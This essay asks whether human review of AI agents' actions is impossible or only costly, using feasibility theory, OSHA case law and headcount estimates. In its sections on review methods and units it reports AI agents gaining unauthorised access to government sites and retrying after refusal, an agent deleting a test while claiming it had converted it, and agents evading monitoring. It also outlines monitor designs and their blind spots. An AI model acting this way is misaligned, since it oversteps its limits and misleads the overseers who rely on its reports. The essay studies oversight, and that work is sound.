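# Is human review of AI agents' actions impossible, or only too expensive?

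## How people review what AI agents do, and the claim that they no longer can

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools in a series of steps, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages, placing orders or making payments. These steps take effect directly, unlike a chatbot's answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it. Companies now run so many agents that, according to some writers, people can no longer check what the agents do. Others think people still could, but that it would cost too much.

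*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) calls definitions of AI agents nebulous and notes that they differ across fields. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a law article on the European Union's AI Act, defines agents as systems that pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. That definition partly decides the question of human review in advance, because it excludes closely supervised systems. The plainer definition, a system that takes a series of steps using tools, leaves open how much a person checks.

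### One task and its actions

Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small office vending machine and told it to stock what employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit.

Suppose an employee asks for an unusual drink. The agent reads the message, searches for suppliers, compares offers, places an order, enters the delivery in the stock list, sets a price and writes back. These steps are illustrative and don't come from the experiment's logs. If each step counts as one action, this small request produces seven actions, most of them dull.

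Claude did parts of the job well, such as spotting demand for speciality drinks and finding the products. But it also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. The mistake was in an ordinary step, setting prices, and would not have looked dramatic at the time. A person with the supplier's invoice could probably have caught it in seconds.

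### Four kinds of review

Under prior approval, an action waits until a person allows it. Inc. Russia describes Watcher, a commercial tool that works partly this way, made by Apollo Research, a company that studies unauthorised behaviour in AI models. Watcher checks a coding agent's actions before they happen for risks such as leaked data or files deleted without permission. A fast general filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which either blocks the action or asks a person to confirm it. Actions that the filter doesn't flag go ahead without human approval.

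Later review looks at an action after the agent has taken it. From 23 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its agents had gained unauthorised access to Australian and US government websites, among others. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, the company then reviewed vast quantities of data to establish the extent of the breaches, reportedly at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Review at that point is too late to prevent the action, but it can still limit the damage. OpenAI said it had informed over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity.

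Both can be full review, in which a person looks at every action, or something less. Sampling is review of a randomly chosen share. The owner of the vending machine might pick one sale in fifty at random and compare the price with the cost. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden modelled such audits in an October 2026 working paper, which Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* summarises. In their model, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold: evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn beforehand what the auditor will pick, and the penalties built into the agent's objective are heavy enough. More auditing deters some violations but gives the agents that still commit them more reason to hide the evidence. These predictions have not been tested on a deployed system.

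An AI overseer is an AI system that checks, blocks or flags the actions of other AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that developers now commonly have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. When Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with improved models and better oversight tools, it added a second agent, the "CEO", in a similar role. Results in the company's own offices improved substantially, but because the models had also changed, this is weak evidence that the CEO helped. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

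### What counts as one thing to review

The number of things to review depends on how the reviewer divides up the agent's work. Suppose a coding agent has to update a set of automated tests. The reviewer could approve the agent's plan at the start, approve each of perhaps forty commands, or read the finished code change.

If, for illustration, a command takes twenty seconds to check and a code change takes fifteen minutes, then checking the forty commands takes a little over thirteen minutes, about as long as checking the one code change. Bundling the steps cuts the number of reviews from forty to one but saves no time, because the single review is so much longer. A figure such as "a billion decisions" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much a person would have to read to judge each one.

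The unit of review also determines what a reviewer can notice. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, gives an example from 8,600 real coding sessions that the research organisation Transluce studied. An agent was updating integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. It failed to convert one test and deleted it, but reported in its closing summary that it had converted the tests. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have missed the deletion, while one who read the code change could have seen it. Zhang found severe cases of agents overselling their success in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about as many.

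Reviewing each action separately can also miss patterns across actions. One of OpenAI's agents was synthesising public data on medical spending. When the Australian Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Either request might look routine to a reviewer who sees it alone, because the warning sign is that the second followed a refusal. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination between agents that is visible only across the group. A person who approves one step of one agent at a time would struggle to notice either.

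### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, gives figures for August on the oversight of the company's own agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions over the month. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, includes these numbers, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds the fullest description of what happened to the decisions.

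An automated online monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or 0.002%, which works out to about 21,000 in the month. A separate offline system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that it flagged one to two cases per 1,000. According to Mint, the offline system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts (written records of an agent's activity) a week. These went to further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reached a person.

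Infobae lists the three variables by which Anthropic assesses the arrangement: coverage, latency (how long the monitoring takes) and escalation rate. Coverage is 100%, but software does that monitoring. The share that reaches people is hard to calculate because the figures count different things, first decisions, then transcripts, then cases. As a rough comparison, a billion decisions in August is around 225 million a week, and people received 50 cases a week, or roughly one for every four and a half million decisions. Employees who set agents to work also see some of what those agents produce, which the 50 cases do not include.

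If those 30,000 agents made all the decisions and ran around the clock, each made one about every 80 seconds on average. Some decisions surely came in bursts, but a person could plausibly follow one agent at that average pace. No single person could follow all the agents together, since they made about 370 decisions a second.

The snapshot covers one internal platform, so it excludes the many agents that Anthropic's customers run. A separate Anthropic study drew on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and it puts average use at 20 hours per user per week. The count of blocked decisions also doesn't show how many harmful decisions the monitor let through, or how many of the 21,000 it blocked were harmless. Anthropic says that individual agents rarely misbehave. A low blocking rate is consistent with that statement,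 but it is equally consistent with a monitor that misses many harmful decisions.

Anthropic also reported these figures itself, and when it published them it was still planning to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such metrics. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal Anthropic data for a November 2026 report, but the report was about the pace of development, and Anthropic made substantial redactions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

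### "Cannot" and "costs too much"

Writers make two different claims in response to numbers this large, and often treat them as one. The first is that people cannot oversee agents at the speed and scale at which the agents work. The second is that people could, but it would cost at least as much as the agents are worth. A larger budget or cheaper reviewers would weaken the second claim, but neither would help if the first is true.

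Emre Kazim argues most bluntly that humans cannot meaningfully supervise AI at machine speed and scale, in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). He says a weekly review or a sampled audit is not real oversight for systems that change thousands of times a second, and concludes that AI should govern AI within limits that people set. Kazim has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because he is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. Some of his most striking figures also come from systems that don't use tools to carry out a task in a series of steps, such as a fraud model that evaluates millions of transactions an hour and a recommendation engine that influences billions of interactions a day. Their output is a poor guide to how many actions an agent takes.

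An article on Mondaq, a website for professional commentary, makes a narrower case, and I think few short pieces on the subject make a stronger one.

Its author used to advise companies to keep a person in the loop and fit a kill switch, but now considers this impossible where it is needed most, with complex agents whose actions have serious consequences, such as orchestrating payments or giving regulated advice. The article attributes this to the agents' opacity, their speed, the volume of data and their dealings with unknown outside parties. Hiring more reviewers could help with the volume of data, since they could divide it among themselves, but it would not make an opaque system any clearer.

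Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has said something similar about reviewing agents' actions afterwards. He was one of three auditors of a July 2026 incident in which a large group of agents coordinated their actions. According to Inc. Russia, he said the amount of data made it physically impossible to work out what had happened without AI. That is persuasive for a handful of auditors with a few weeks, but less obviously true if a thousand people had a year to read the data.

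Gardhouse and colleagues treat the difficulty of oversight separately from its cost. They write that effective oversight is difficult in practice where agents operate at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another, and that limited understanding of how agents reason hinders it further. "Difficult" is a much weaker claim than Kazim's "cannot". Citing Kolt's earlier article *Governing AI Agents*, they add that even where effective oversight remains possible, it can impose significant costs and undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own.

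Evidence from inside Anthropic mostly concerns how expensive review is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the new bottleneck there, which delays work but doesn't make it impossible. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1, and that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Instead of reading it all, employees have started building tools that make the agents' work visible and monitoring the pipelines. Few employers would want their staff to spend half the week reading, but the reading would fit into the week. Checking every action behind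 that output would presumably take longer.

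## What it means to call review infeasible

Anthropic's non-technical employees could read everything their agents produce if they spent half the week on it. Many employers would call that infeasible, but they would also use the word for a check that nobody could carry out at any price. The word can describe four different situations: a hard limit may rule out review altogether; review may be possible only if the agents do less or work more slowly; it may cost more than the harm it prevents; or it may be worth its cost, but firms drop it because their rivals do.

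### Four situations, with an example of each

All the figures in these examples are assumptions, chosen for illustration.

A hard limit is an obstacle to review that no amount of spending can remove, for a stated volume, speed and quality of review. Suppose an agent trades shares, and each order is worthless unless it reaches the exchange within ten milliseconds. No person can read an order in that time, so hiring more reviewers wouldn't help. Human approval of every order before it is sent is therefore impossible at that speed, but the firm could still pay staff to review the day's orders afterwards.

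A person can approve each of a coding agent's commands before it runs if the agent slows down. Suppose the agent takes ten seconds to produce a command and a person takes twenty seconds to check it. Without review, the agent runs 360 commands an hour. If every command waits for approval, and the agent needs the result of one before it can write the next, each command takes thirty seconds and the agent runs 120 an hour. A second reviewer wouldn't speed this up, because only one command is waiting at a time. A firm could recover the lost output by running three agents on separate tasks, each with its own reviewer, but each task would still take three times as long.

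Calendar edits are slow and easy to understand, so a person could approve every one. If a check takes fifteen seconds of someone's time at $40 an hour, it costs about 17 cents. If one edit in 200 is wrong and a wrong edit costs $10 to fix, the expected harm is 5 cents per edit. With these numbers, review is uneconomic, because even a reviewer who caught every mistake would cost more than three times what the review saved.

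Checking large payments can easily be worth the cost. Suppose each check costs $10, one payment in 10,000 is mistaken or fraudulent, and such a payment loses $500,000 on average. The expected loss is $50 per payment, so a reviewer who catches half the bad payments saves an average of $25 per $10 check. But if most of the loss falls on people other than the firm and its customers, a firm that raises its fee by $10 to pay for the check loses customers to rivals that don't check, although everyone together would be better off if every firm checked. A firm that gives up the check for that reason has dropped review under competition.

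Changing the details of an example can change whether review is feasible. If the calendar belongs to a hospital's operating theatre, a wrong edit might cost thousands of dollars, so a fifteen-second check is worth the time. If the trading agent is buying shares for a pension fund over several weeks, its orders can probably wait for a person to review them.

### Hard and soft constraints

Political philosophers have a similar difficulty with the word, because they often reject one another's proposals as infeasible. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith 2012) proposed two tests, a categorical one and a comparative one. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith 2012) states them as probabilities. An outcome O passes the categorical test if some person or organised group has an available action A that gives it some chance of coming about (P(O | A) > 0). On the comparative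 test, an outcome is more feasible the higher that probability is under the best available action.

Hard constraints determine whether an outcome is feasible at all. Logic and the laws of nature are permanent hard constraints, but Lawford-Smith also includes temporary ones, such as the absolute limits of a budget or a workforce. Soft constraints, such as economic systems, institutions and culture, make an outcome less likely without ruling it out, and people can weaken them over the years.

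One of her examples fits review quite closely. Someone has to pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they go bad. One picker can't do it, however hard she works, but a fruit-pickers' union can. Whether the harvest is feasible depends on how many grapes there are, how soon they spoil and who is available to pick them.

Lawford-Smith adds that an outcome can be feasible and still not be worth its cost, as with reviewing the calendar edits. She also treats other people's motivation as a soft constraint on what someone can achieve, but she doesn't count that person's own unwillingness. A payment firm can therefore argue that its rivals' behaviour makes review harder to sustain, but it can't cite its own reluctance to pay.

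Gilabert (2017) says in *Justice and Feasibility* that conflict with a hard constraint cancels a supposed duty, while conflict with a soft constraint may weaken it. He also advises against using a fixed threshold to turn degrees of feasibility into a yes or no, because that hides differences between options on the same side of the threshold. A company that calls review infeasible is claiming that it has no duty to review, but often its reasons support only a weaker duty.

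Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that money, institutions and technology have hard limits too, even if those limits are difficult to find. He starts from the production possibility frontier in economics, which marks off the combinations of goods an economy can produce from its inputs. Whatever people spend on one goal is unavailable for another. He also appeals to ordinary speech. When a former Indian civil servant said it wasn't feasible for India to do more about climate change with the technology of the time, he clearly didn't mean that doing more would break a law of nature.

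Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that some resource constraints can be hard and others soft, and that the relevant resources are those available to a particular person or group, not to the world as a whole. Silva can find out whether he can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday without knowing whether he could also cook every other dish he likes. He leaves the question of whether he could do them all to a later stage, when someone has to decide what to do all things considered.

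Silva is right about a single firm, though Lawford-Smith had already counted the absolute limits of budgets and workforces as hard constraints. But Wiens's point matters for claims about whole industries. Any one bank could probably hire enough accountants to check its agents' payments, but the banks might not all be able to do so in the same year, because they would be hiring from the same pool. Anyone who claims there is a shortage of reviewers should therefore specify whose agents need review and by what date, since more people can train for the work.

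### What "feasible" meant in workplace-safety law

American courts have had to decide what "feasible" requires of an industry. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required the government to set limits on toxic materials that protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". In 1978 OSHA, the agency responsible, set a limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease. By one estimate, at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers had the most disabling form of the disease. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost the whole industry $656.5 million. The industry sued, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the costs and the benefits.

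In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the US Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three. The majority used the dictionary definition of "feasible", "capable of being done". It reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by placing workers' health above everything except what would make protecting it unachievable. If a cost-benefit test supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air and a feasibility test supported 500, requiring the cost-benefit test would force OSHA to choose the weaker limit. The majority also cited a 1978 law on offshore drilling, which requires the best technology that is economically feasible, except where the extra benefits clearly don't justify the extra costs. That exception would be redundant if "feasible" already required weighing costs against benefits.

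In *Donovan*, OSHA itself had argued that the Act didn't require it to weigh costs against benefits. But the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which rules on disputes over OSHA's citations, had interpreted "feasible" to mean that "all relevant cost and benefit factors must be weighed". The Commission's *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) describes how *Donovan* superseded that precedent.

Cost still mattered after *Donovan*, but as part of deciding whether a rule was feasible. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall*, decided in August 1980, the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed OSHA's limit on lead in workplace air. The Environmental Law Reporter (1980) summarises the court's view that a rule may not require what firms physically cannot do, and may not bankrupt a substantial number of firms in an industry. The court accepted that an economically feasible rule could be a heavy financial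 burden and could even close some firms that had fallen behind the others. A rule was economically infeasible only if it threatened the industry's existence or competitive structure.

To prove technical feasibility, OSHA had to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could develop and install controls that met the limit in most of its operations. The controls didn't have to exist yet, and the primary lead smelters had ten years to meet the final limit. Workers could wear respirators where the controls didn't meet the limit. On economic feasibility, OSHA estimated that reaching an interim limit would cost these smelters 0.4 to 0.6 cents per pound of lead, and the court agreed that they could pass this on to buyers. The court also noted that giving competing firms the same deadline can prevent a rule from harming competition between them. In the payments example, a common rule would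 likewise keep any firm from undercutting the others by skipping the check.

Some industries did win on feasibility. The court upheld most of the lead rule but told OSHA to reconsider its feasibility for certain industries (OSHA, 1981). Six of them challenged the new findings. The D.C. Circuit (1991) held that OSHA lacked substantial evidence that the rule was economically feasible for makers of brass and bronze ingots, but sided with the agency on everything else.

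A law on AI agents that used "feasible" in the *Donovan* sense could require a person to approve every calendar edit, however little harm this prevented, as long as the industry could afford it. Legislators who want review only where it is worth its cost would have to say so in the law. Some statutes require human review "if technically feasible", and under that wording it may not even matter whether an industry can afford it.

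The lead rule also shows that a rule need not fail as a whole even if some operations can't meet it. A rule for trading agents could require people to limit the size of orders in advance and review them later, and require prior approval only for trades that can wait.

### Infeasible at what volume, speed and quality?

Anyone who says that people cannot review what agents do is assuming a volume of actions, a speed and a quality of review. If agents take N actions per second and one adequate check takes t seconds, then N × t people must be reviewing at any moment. For the coding agent running at full speed, N is 0.1 and t is 20, so two people could keep up by checking commands after they had run.

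Prior approval also requires that t, the time one person takes to check an action, be no greater than w, the longest the action can wait. A company with enough money can hire the N × t reviewers it needs, as long as there are people to hire, but hiring more of them doesn't help when an action can't wait long enough for one person to check it.

Whoever deploys the agents has a good deal of control over two of these quantities. The deployer decides how many agents to run, which determines N, and often how long an action may wait. One person could plausibly follow a single agent on Anthropic's main internal platform, but the company ran about 30,000 at once, which was too many for any one person. Emre Kazim claims that people can't supervise AI at machine speed and scale, and that may well be true of all those agents together. He concludes that AI must do the supervising, but this follows only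 if the speed and scale are fixed, and the firms he is advising choose both.

A firm has less choice about the quality of review. It can shorten t by telling reviewers to glance at each action, but they will then catch less. It also can't simply decide that its reviewers will understand what they read. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that further review can make up for a reviewer's slips but not for a lack of the understanding needed to find a given kind of failure. They doubt that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software means much, because even the people developing the software often don't understand what a change will affect. If they are right, a firm that slowed its coding agents down would gain less from prior approval than one would expect from the arithmetic.

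The speed isn't always a choice either. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for a person to supervise. If the injector were slowed enough for someone to approve each squirt of fuel, the engine wouldn't work, so engineers control it by defining its limits in advance. An agent that defends a computer network might be in the same position if the attacker moves faster than a person can read. In such cases the task requires that speed, and the deployer can only choose whether to give the task to a machine at all.

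The high-speed trader is harder to classify. Its firm needs the speed mainly because other traders are fast, so it can't slow down alone and stay in that business, but an exchange could slow everyone down together. For the coding agent, speed is mostly a convenience. Manheim and Homewood write that controls fixed in advance may be the only viable strategy because of "the speed of the system or the economics of requiring human involvement". A firm that cites speed would have to show that the action can't wait, and a firm that cites economics would have to show how much the delay and the reviewers would cost.

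The work a firm loses when review slows an agent down is a cost, and anyone deciding whether review is worthwhile should count it. It is still useful to distinguish this delay from an ordinary shortage of money, because a larger review budget can pay for more people to check calendar edits but can't remove the coding agent's twenty-second wait at each command.

### Who chooses the total?

A better reply is that no one chooses the total volume, although each firm chooses its own. Many firms and individual users decide separately how many agents to run, so if one firm halves its number, the total hardly changes. A state that limits agents at home has little control over those running abroad.

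Lawford-Smith's account supports this reply. She counts organised groups among those who can bring about an outcome, but not people who act at the same time without coordinating. She doesn't want global carbon neutrality to count as feasible, even though it is possible, because it would depend on many countries acting together. Wiens adds that even well-meaning people may be unable to bring themselves to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate too.

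The number of AI agents is a good objection to the proposal that people check every action of every agent in the world, which nobody is currently in a position to bring about. It is a poor excuse for a single firm, because Anthropic decides how many agents run on its own platform, whatever the world total. The firm can say that restraint would lose it business, but that is a soft constraint, and it concerns how rivals and customers behave rather than what reviewers can do.

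People who aren't coordinated can also start coordinating. Lawford-Smith treats forming a group as an action that is sometimes available, if others are willing. The lead rule bound all the American smelters at once, and OSHA concluded that they could raise their prices despite foreign competition. Software work probably moves abroad more easily than lead smelting does, so the reply is stronger against a national rule for AI agents than it would have been against the lead rule.

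### The oversight gap

A shortfall in review doesn't prove that people can't keep up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides terms that help to distinguish the two. It deals with AI systems that take over parts of AI research, and it defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight that research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing the AI's output for errors.

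They treat oversight capacity as a separate quantity, covering the expertise, labour and monitoring tools an organisation could use for oversight. An organisation may have this capacity but leave it unused because of expense or negligence.

Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 100 code changes a day that need a person's review, and its staff could review 80 but review only 30. The oversight gap is the 70 changes that go unreviewed. The staff could review 50 of those without any added capacity. Only the other 20 exceed what the staff can handle, and the laboratory might deal with them by hiring reviewers or having its agents write less code. We therefore can't tell from the gap of 70 whether any hard limit exists.

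The gap can also widen or narrow even if what people can review stays the same. Chan and colleagues note that automation could give researchers more time for oversight, and that agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. But agents produce more work that needs review, and people who no longer do the research themselves may lose the detailed knowledge needed to find errors. Researchers may also spend the time they save on making AI more capable, which could increase the need for oversight.

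People disagree about how much oversight a laboratory needs, because oversight costs money and can slow research, and they weigh these drawbacks differently. Chan and colleagues avoid the dispute by tracking changes in the need for oversight instead of its absolute level. That is sensible for following a trend within one company, but it provides no agreed figure for when the gap has closed.

The figure of 50 cases a week reaching a person at Anthropic has the same ambiguity, because it doesn't show how many cases staff could have handled. Chan and colleagues propose, among other measurements, recording how researchers divide their time and studying in retrospect how well oversight worked. The time records would be fairly easy to collect, while the retrospective studies would take the most effort. If the time records showed that staff had hours to spare while cases went unread, a shortage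 of people would not be the reason, and the company would have to explain why it chose not to review them.

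## Whether there are enough people to review every action

Even if a laboratory's staff have hours to spare, there may be far too few of them to look at everything. N × t counts only the people at work at any one moment, and reviewers also sleep and take holidays. A firm that wanted to know how many people to hire could use a monthly version:

reviewers needed = actions per month × share reviewed × time per review ÷ reviewing hours per person per month

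### The headcount for one firm

Anthropic's agents made a billion decisions in August. If each counts as one action and gets 30 seconds of review, reviewing them all would take 8.3 million hours. That would require about 64,000 people, assuming each spends 130 hours a month reviewing, which leaves some paid time for leave, training and breaks. At five minutes per action, it would require about 640,000.

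Approving every action in advance would take more people than this, because actions arrive in bursts and the firm would need enough reviewers for the busiest hour. Reviewers who check actions afterwards can work through a backlog.

Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic has over 3,500 employees. If 3,500 people spent all their working time on review, they would have about 1.6 seconds for each action. At 30 seconds per action, they could review about 5% of the actions.

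Other companies have built reviewing workforces closer to the size required. Facebook had about 15,000 content moderators in 2020, most of them working for contractors, and TikTok said in 2024 that more than 40,000 people worked on trust and safety, though not all of them review posts. The larger required headcount, 640,000, is slightly more than the staff of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company with about 600,000 employees in 2025. Anthropic couldn't hire that many people in a month, and moderators who apply a written policy to posts might not be able to judge code. But the world clearly has 640,000 people who could do office work.

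The number of reviewers needed falls in proportion to the share of actions reviewed. Reviewing 1% of the billion actions for five minutes each takes about 6,400 people, still nearly twice Anthropic's staff.

Fewer reviewers are also needed if they check finished work instead of each action. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, was processing 275 million commits a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program, and one commit may result from dozens of an agent's actions. If each commit takes fifteen minutes to check (an assumption), checking all of them, including those that people wrote, would take about 2.3 million full-time reviewers. Checking only Claude Code's public commits, 2.6 million a week, would take about 22,000. Both numbers are large, but the world has tens of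 millions of software developers. However, someone who reads only the commit would miss some of the agent's actions, such as opening a file without permission.

### Reading everything that AI systems produce

The shortage of people looks much worse if they have to review everything AI produces. AI companies measure that output in tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word.

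Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading one quadrillion tokens (a million billion) takes about 52.5 billion hours. If that is one month's output, reading it all would take about 400 million full-time readers. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the number of readers needed ranges from roughly 320 million to 550 million.

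Speed-reading wouldn't help much. Brysbaert cites a 2016 review which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed, reading each quadrillion tokens a month would take nearly 100 million people. Judging whether something is correct presumably takes longer than reading it.

Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). Reading them all would take about 1.3 billion people. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that China was using more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June, or about 15 quadrillion a month, which would take about 6 billion people to read. Together they would require more than 7 billion readers, about twice the world's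 labour force of roughly 3.7 billion. This total excludes most of the output of American companies other than Google.

These totals overstate how much there is to review. They count the tokens models read as well as the tokens they write, and an agent may reread the same documents many times during a task. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such figures mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of real use. If, for illustration, models wrote only a tenth of the tokens, reading what they wrote would take about 740 million people, a fifth of the labour force. If they wrote a fiftieth, it would take about 150 million. Using so many people this way would be absurd, but the number of people alive wouldn't rule it out.

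Much of the output also isn't agents' actions. People who ask a chatbot a question, for example, usually read the answer themselves. But a reviewer often has to read some of what an agent read, as well as what it did. To judge a reply to a customer's complaint, the reviewer has to know what the customer complained about.

### How growth turns a cost into a limit

If the time per review stays the same, the number of reviewers has to double whenever the number of actions doubles. Starting from 64,000 reviewers, it would take about 16 doublings to need the world's whole labour force, or between 12 and 13 starting from 640,000.

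No public series tracks how many actions agents take, so token totals must serve as a proxy. Google's monthly total rose from 480 trillion to over 3.2 quadrillion in the year to May 2026, doubling every 4.4 months. Google's traffic from outside developers, whose software sends requests directly to its models, grew a little more slowly. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put this traffic at 7 billion tokens a minute, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports nearly 32 billion a year later, a doubling about every 5.5 months. Official Chinese figures imply the fastest growth of the three. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) reports a rise from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to over 140 trillion by late March 2026, a doubling about every two and a half months.

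The table shows how long it would take one platform, starting at a billion actions a month, to need every worker in the world to review its actions. The twelve-month doubling time is an assumption, included to show what happens if growth slows sharply.

| Doubling time | Years, at 30 seconds per action | Years, at five minutes per action |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (China, 2024 to 2026) | 3.3 | 2.6 |
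| 4.4 months (all Google products) | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| 5.5 months (Google's outside developers) | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 12 months (assumed) | 15.8 | 12.5 |

All of these dates are very uncertain. Google's total doubled about every two months in the year to May 2025, but growth slowed to a doubling about every ten months between June and October, then sped up again. The Chinese figures are even harder to interpret. The daily total rose by 40% in the first quarter of 2026 and more than tripled in the second. Usage may have grown sharply, or the authorities may have changed what they count.

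The figures for 2025 are odd too. *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (Tang, 2026) reports that daily use rose from over 1 trillion tokens to 100 trillion during the year. At a constant percentage rate of growth, the year's total would be about 8 quadrillion tokens, but the official total is 21.1 quadrillion. Either most of the growth came early or the two figures measure different things. *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* (Zhang, 2026) notes that no independent data was immediately available to check the official numbers.

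Some growth inside AI companies is faster than anything in the table. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 in October, up 62% from September. At that rate, use would double in about six weeks, but this is only one month's change. OpenAI also measured use in dollars at list prices, so a switch to more expensive models would raise the figure even if the agents took no more actions.

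Token use may also grow faster than the number of actions, for example if models write longer reasoning before each step. Sixteen doublings is a very long run for any trend, and would take the platform from a billion actions a month to about 58 trillion, or roughly 7,000 for every person alive. Shortages of chips or electricity might stop the growth long before then, or people might run out of uses for the agents.

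The limit is closer if we count all the firms that run agents, not just one platform. If together they take a hundred times as many actions as that platform (another assumption), they are already six or seven doublings ahead of it. If the number of actions doubles every 4.4 months, reviewing them all would require the whole labour force within three and a half years, even at 30 seconds per action.

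### People who can judge the work

Most of the world's 3.7 billion workers couldn't tell whether a database change is safe or a dose of medicine is right. Far fewer people can, so as agents took more actions, the world would run out of qualified reviewers before it ran out of workers.

Suppose the world has 30 million professional software developers, a round number within the range of published estimates. Spending five minutes on each of the billion actions would take 640,000 people, only about 2% of those developers. The platform would need all 30 million after five to six doublings, which would take about two years at one doubling every 4.4 months, or five and a half years at one every twelve months.

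The result is similar for lawyers. If 1% of the billion actions each needed five minutes of a lawyer's time, one firm would need about 6,400 lawyers. The United States has about 1.3 million, enough for that firm, but around 200 firms of the same size would need all of them.

Training more reviewers helps only if the volume of actions grows slowly. An American lawyer normally spends three years at law school after a first degree, and a doctor spends four years at medical school and at least three more in residency. In three years, a volume that doubles every 4.4 months grows nearly 300-fold. One that doubles every twelve months grows eightfold, still more than law schools could plausibly match.

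Chan and colleagues noted that automation can free people's time for oversight, so it may supply some of the reviewers it requires. If checking a piece of work takes less time than doing it, the people who used to do the work could review all of it until agents produce much more than those people did. If checking takes a quarter of the time, for example, the original workforce could keep up until output quadrupled. At the growth rates above, that would take less than a year.

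Having enough reviewers also depends on a steady supply of people who have learned the work. According to Inc. Russia's account of Anthropic's workforce study, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, and openings for them have dropped noticeably since December. Business Today's report on the same study suggests that companies may need fewer beginners because engineers hand most entry-level tasks to AI.

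If becoming a good reviewer of complex code takes about five years of practice, which is a guess, then the juniors companies don't hire in 2026 won't be available as reviewers in 2031. Companies can't all solve this by hiring from the same pool, just as banks that need accountants can't. Anthropic's figures are weak evidence that companies across the economy are already hiring fewer juniors, since they describe one fast-growing company. Because that company is hiring more people overall, a smaller share of juniors may not even mean fewer of them. People may also learn to judge code by directing agents instead of writing it themselves.

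### What hiring can solve

A single firm today could get enough reviewers if it paid for them. Tens of thousands of people could review a billion actions briefly, and hundreds of thousands could review them with some care. Recruiting them would take time, and for specialised work there might be too few qualified people for several years, but the firm could run fewer agents until it had enough reviewers.

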